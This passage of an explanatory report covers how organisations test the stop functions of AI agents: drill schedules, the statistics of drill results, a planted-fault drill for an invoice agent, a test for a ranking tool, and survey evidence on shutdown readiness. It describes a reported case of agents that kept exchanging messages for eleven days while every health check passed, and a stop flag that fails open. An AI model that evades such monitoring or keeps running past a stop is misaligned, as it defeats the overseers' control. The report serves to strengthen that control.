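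The EU rules that require kill functionality also require trading firms to assess and validate their systems every year. In the United States, the rule that the SEC applied to Knight requires brokers to review their risk controls at least annually. A yearly review is useful for checking documents and responsibilities, but on its own it is too infrequent for software that changes every two weeks.

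Some software companies go further and cause small failures deliberately, a practice called fault injection. Netflix built a program called Chaos Monkey that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were available to respond, so its services had to survive the loss of any one server. The invoice company could do this on a small scale by taking the stop-flag store offline for one minute and checking that the gateway refuses payments.

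For the invoice agent, a reasonable starting schedule would be an automated test every night and after each change, a tabletop exercise and an announced live stop twice a year, and one unannounced stop a year. The company can then adjust the schedule based on the results.

### What a run of successes proves

If a stop procedure has worked in all of its last 30 drills, that record rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 10%. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of 30 successes in a row would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it were 5%, the chance would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%, which is too high to rule that rate out.

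To show that the failure rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 successful drills in a row. At one drill a month, that would take 25 years, and the agent and most of the staff would have changed long before then. Even one failure in 30 drills raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 15%.

A test program can stop a copy of the system 300 times in one night, but the results are evidence only about that copy and the faults the program tried. The runs also resemble each other. If they all use short queues, the tests don't cover long ones.

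Response times are more informative than a list of passes. If the accounts department takes six minutes to stop the agent in one drill, nine in the next and 13 in the third, something is getting worse, even if all three drills count as passes. With only a few drills a year, the company should record every response time and look for the cause of the slowest.

### A drill for the invoice agent

The following unannounced drill uses a planted fault that cannot send money outside the company. The pass marks are based on the €30,000 loss the company earlier decided it could bear.

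**Preparation.** An internal auditor runs the drill. A week before, she sets up six fictitious suppliers whose bank accounts all belong to the company. The agent pays them for 60 invoices of €1,500 each. For the drill, she prepares copies of these invoices, each with one digit of the invoice number changed, and adds matching orders so that the agent will pay them.

The planted fault is a set of 60 repeated invoices, which go to the front of the agent's queue at 10:00 on a Tuesday. The checking program raises an alert because they resemble earlier invoices. The automatic limit counts only exact matches, so the agent keeps paying until a person stops it or the invoices run out, which takes 30 minutes at two payments a minute.

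The managing director has approved the drill, and an IT specialist who is not on call that day can end it at any moment. The company has also warned the bank, because 60 payments to new accounts may look like fraud. The accountant, her colleagues, the finance director and the administrator on call know only that the company holds surprise drills and does not punish anyone for the results.

Timing starts when the agent pays the first repeated invoice. The auditor takes the times from the gateway's log and the bank's record, because people remember times poorly after a stressful morning.

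A member of staff has to notice the fault and pause the agent. The administrator deactivates it and works through the checklist for confirming that it is off. The clerks and the matching program then process invoices for two hours, after which the auditor announces that it was a drill.

The auditor ends the drill early if a real fault appears or if someone is about to freeze the whole bank account, which would stop payroll.

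| Measure | Pass mark | Example result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 4 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Time to decide | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time to stop | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Duplicate payments, including those waiting at the bank | 20 | 28 |
| Time to confirm, counted from the pause | 30 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Backlog two hours after the pause | 60 invoices | 90 invoices |

The first three pass marks add up to seven minutes, the longest the agent can run without exceeding the €30,000 loss limit. The limit of 20 payments includes six that may be waiting at the bank. In the example result, the drill failed because the agent ran for 11 minutes and made 28 payments worth €42,000. Nobody noticed the problem for the first nine minutes, so a louder or clearer alert might have helped, but a better pause button would not have.

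Another problem is that the clerks and the matching program started late. Invoices arrive at two a minute, and together they can keep up once they start, so a backlog of 90 means they started 45 minutes after the pause instead of 30. The company should find out whether someone's log-in had expired or nobody had told the clerks to begin. After the restart, the agent will need about three hours to clear the backlog.

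Before the restart, the auditor removes the invented suppliers, cancels any repeated invoices still in the queue and corrects the ledger. A second person checks this work, because inventing a supplier is also a common way to steal from a company.

A later drill should include a stop that does not work. Perez argues that people should treat failure in complex, tightly coupled systems as normal and have safeguards for when a stop fails. The auditor could disconnect the pause button in advance, with the IT specialist ready to halt the agent if needed. The drill would then test whether the accountant notices that payments are continuing and knows to ask the administrator to cancel the credential.

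### A test for the ranking tool

The ranking tool's slower fault needs a different test. The tester can use invented applications on a copy of the tool's output, so no real applicant loses a place.

In the first part, the tester prepares a list of 1,000 applications with 40 planted errors: 20 clearly unqualified applicants in the top 200 and 20 clearly qualified ones below it. The recruiter should reject the 20 unqualified applicants, but he will miss almost all of the 20 qualified ones because he reads only the top 200. Even if he also reads 30 applications chosen at random from the whole list, there is a more than 50% chance that none of those 20 will be among them. A low score here is caused by the procedure, so urging him to concentrate would not improve it.

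The second part tests the analyst who adds up the totals. The tester gives her 40 invented sets of ten-week results. The tool is fair in 20 of them and takes six places a week from one group in the other 20. The limit for an investigation is 40 places, so by chance about three of the biased sets will stay within it and one of the fair sets will cross it. The tester knows which sets cross the limit, and the analyst should flag exactly those. If she misses any, her spreadsheet or method is at fault, and the company finds the fault in an afternoon instead of after ten weeks.

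The last part checks that the suspension works. The analyst suspends the tool, and the tester submits a made-up application. The application should receive no score, the recruiter's screen should show that the list is unranked, and no rejections should go out. One working day from the analyst's warning to the suspension is a reasonable pass mark, because applicants lose about six places a week to the bias.

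### Harm from live tests

Live tests can cause the kind of trouble they are meant to prevent. Rausand and Lundteigen note that shutting down and restarting a plant always adds some risk. Stopping an office system during live work creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because it can leave a payment half finished or a supplier unpaid.

Testers sometimes bypass one protective function to test another, then forget to restore it. Operations Engineer's *Testing of safety systems* recommends making the removal of every bypass part of the test and having a second person check important steps. The planted invoices in the drill partly avoid this risk because they pass the automatic limit without anyone switching it off. The later drill does need a check that the disconnected button has been reconnected.

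Staff may dismiss a real fault as part of the exercise if it occurs during a drill or soon after one. They should therefore treat every alarm as real until the auditor tells them otherwise. Too many surprise drills would make this rule hard to follow.

If a drill costs about €4,000, as much as a needless stop, it pays for itself when it shortens one later emergency by 80 seconds. An annual drill is easily worth its cost for an agent that goes wrong about once a year, but not for a tool that only suggests meeting times. If a stop could injure someone, as with a robot or a vehicle, staff should do unannounced drills on a simulator and practise stopping the real machine only under controlled conditions.

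### Whether drills flatter the procedure

Drills can make a procedure look better than it is. Managers may schedule them for a quiet morning when the best administrator is on duty, and the planted fault may be one that the designers already know how to catch. After a few drills, staff may also recognise the pattern. If a manager's bonus depends on the pass rate, the drills will probably become easier.

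This objection is largely right about announced drills, and unannounced drills only partly overcome it. Someone outside the department should choose the fault and the time, including some evenings and holidays. The company should judge the department on its first attempt, not on a repeat after everyone has learned the correct response. If a department passes every drill, it may need harder ones.

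The accounts department can also record how long people take to notice and respond to unstaged alarms, and compare those times with the results from drills. At the alarm rates assumed earlier, it would receive three or four such alarms a year, most of them false. If people take six minutes in drills and 15 minutes with unstaged alarms, the 15-minute figure is the better guide to the next emergency.

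Drills can cover only faults that someone has imagined. *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches* (Hemingway, 2026), a technology blogger's report, retells an account of four research agents that ran for eleven days while two of them passed messages back and forth thousands of times a day. Every health check passed, and people discovered the problem only when they opened a bill for $47,000. The account is second-hand, but a company whose drills simulated only crashes and errors would have been no better prepared. A spending cap would have limited the loss even if nobody had recognised the fault.

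### What is known about AI tools

Providers publish little about how they test their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents and found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of them, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Only four had safety documents about the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it. The distinction matters because whether a stop works depends largely on the program and tools around the model.

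Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them. Four agents that act autonomously had none: Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agents. On some business platforms, customers could only stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, so a customer with one faulty invoice agent would have to halt the others too.

Staufer and colleagues relied on public information up to the end of 2025 and did not test the agents, so some agents may have stop functions that aren't documented, or documented ones that don't work. The companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The index is good evidence of what a buyer can find out, but weaker evidence of what the products can do. The invoice company should ask its software firm for test results and then repeat the most important tests itself.

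Published tests of stop functions are few and small. Khan's work on six frameworks and Munirathinam's trials of stop requests are among the more systematic ones. Hemingway tested four controls on a dummy agent that would otherwise run forever: an external stop flag, a spending limit, a pause for human approval, and a detector of repeated actions. He wrote the code with help from AI and calls it an experiment, not production software.

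The stop function in Hemingway's first example can pass an easy test but fail a realistic one. It reads the stop flag from an environment variable, a setting that a program receives when it starts. The agent halts if someone sets the flag before starting it, but if someone changes the flag in another window during a run, the change does not reach the agent, which keeps running. The agent also keeps running if the flag is missing, although Hemingway recommends controls that stop the agent when they fail. For production, he advises using a separate data store or flag service, which would solve the first problem but not the second. A tester would find both problems by changing the flag during a run and then deleting it.

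Surveys suggest that many organisations have not checked whether they can stop their AI tools. Some of this evidence is weak because it comes from companies that sell products to address the problem. *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says* (Radar Digital) reports a survey by Salt Security, a security vendor, in which 17.5% of respondents said they could interrupt agents automatically. *AI Agents Can Do Many Things, But Who's In Control?* (International Business Times, 2026) reports a survey by the consultancy EY in which fewer than half of chief executives said their organisations could shut down an agent immediately. The two figures measure different abilities, and both rely on unverified answers.

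A poll by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, is somewhat better evidence. It drew more than 3,400 responses, though ISACA also has an interest in the subject because it sells AI training. ISACA (2026) reported that 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, while 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes and 7% thought it would take longer. ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026) adds that 39% did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI. Some of them may work in another department, so their answers do not show that their organisations lacked a process.

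According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk*, 20% of respondents said their organisation had such a process. ISACA's *The AI Security Gap* reports that 12% had a documented process that they tested regularly. Since 32% believed they could halt a system within an hour, at least 20% of all respondents believed this without having a regularly tested process.
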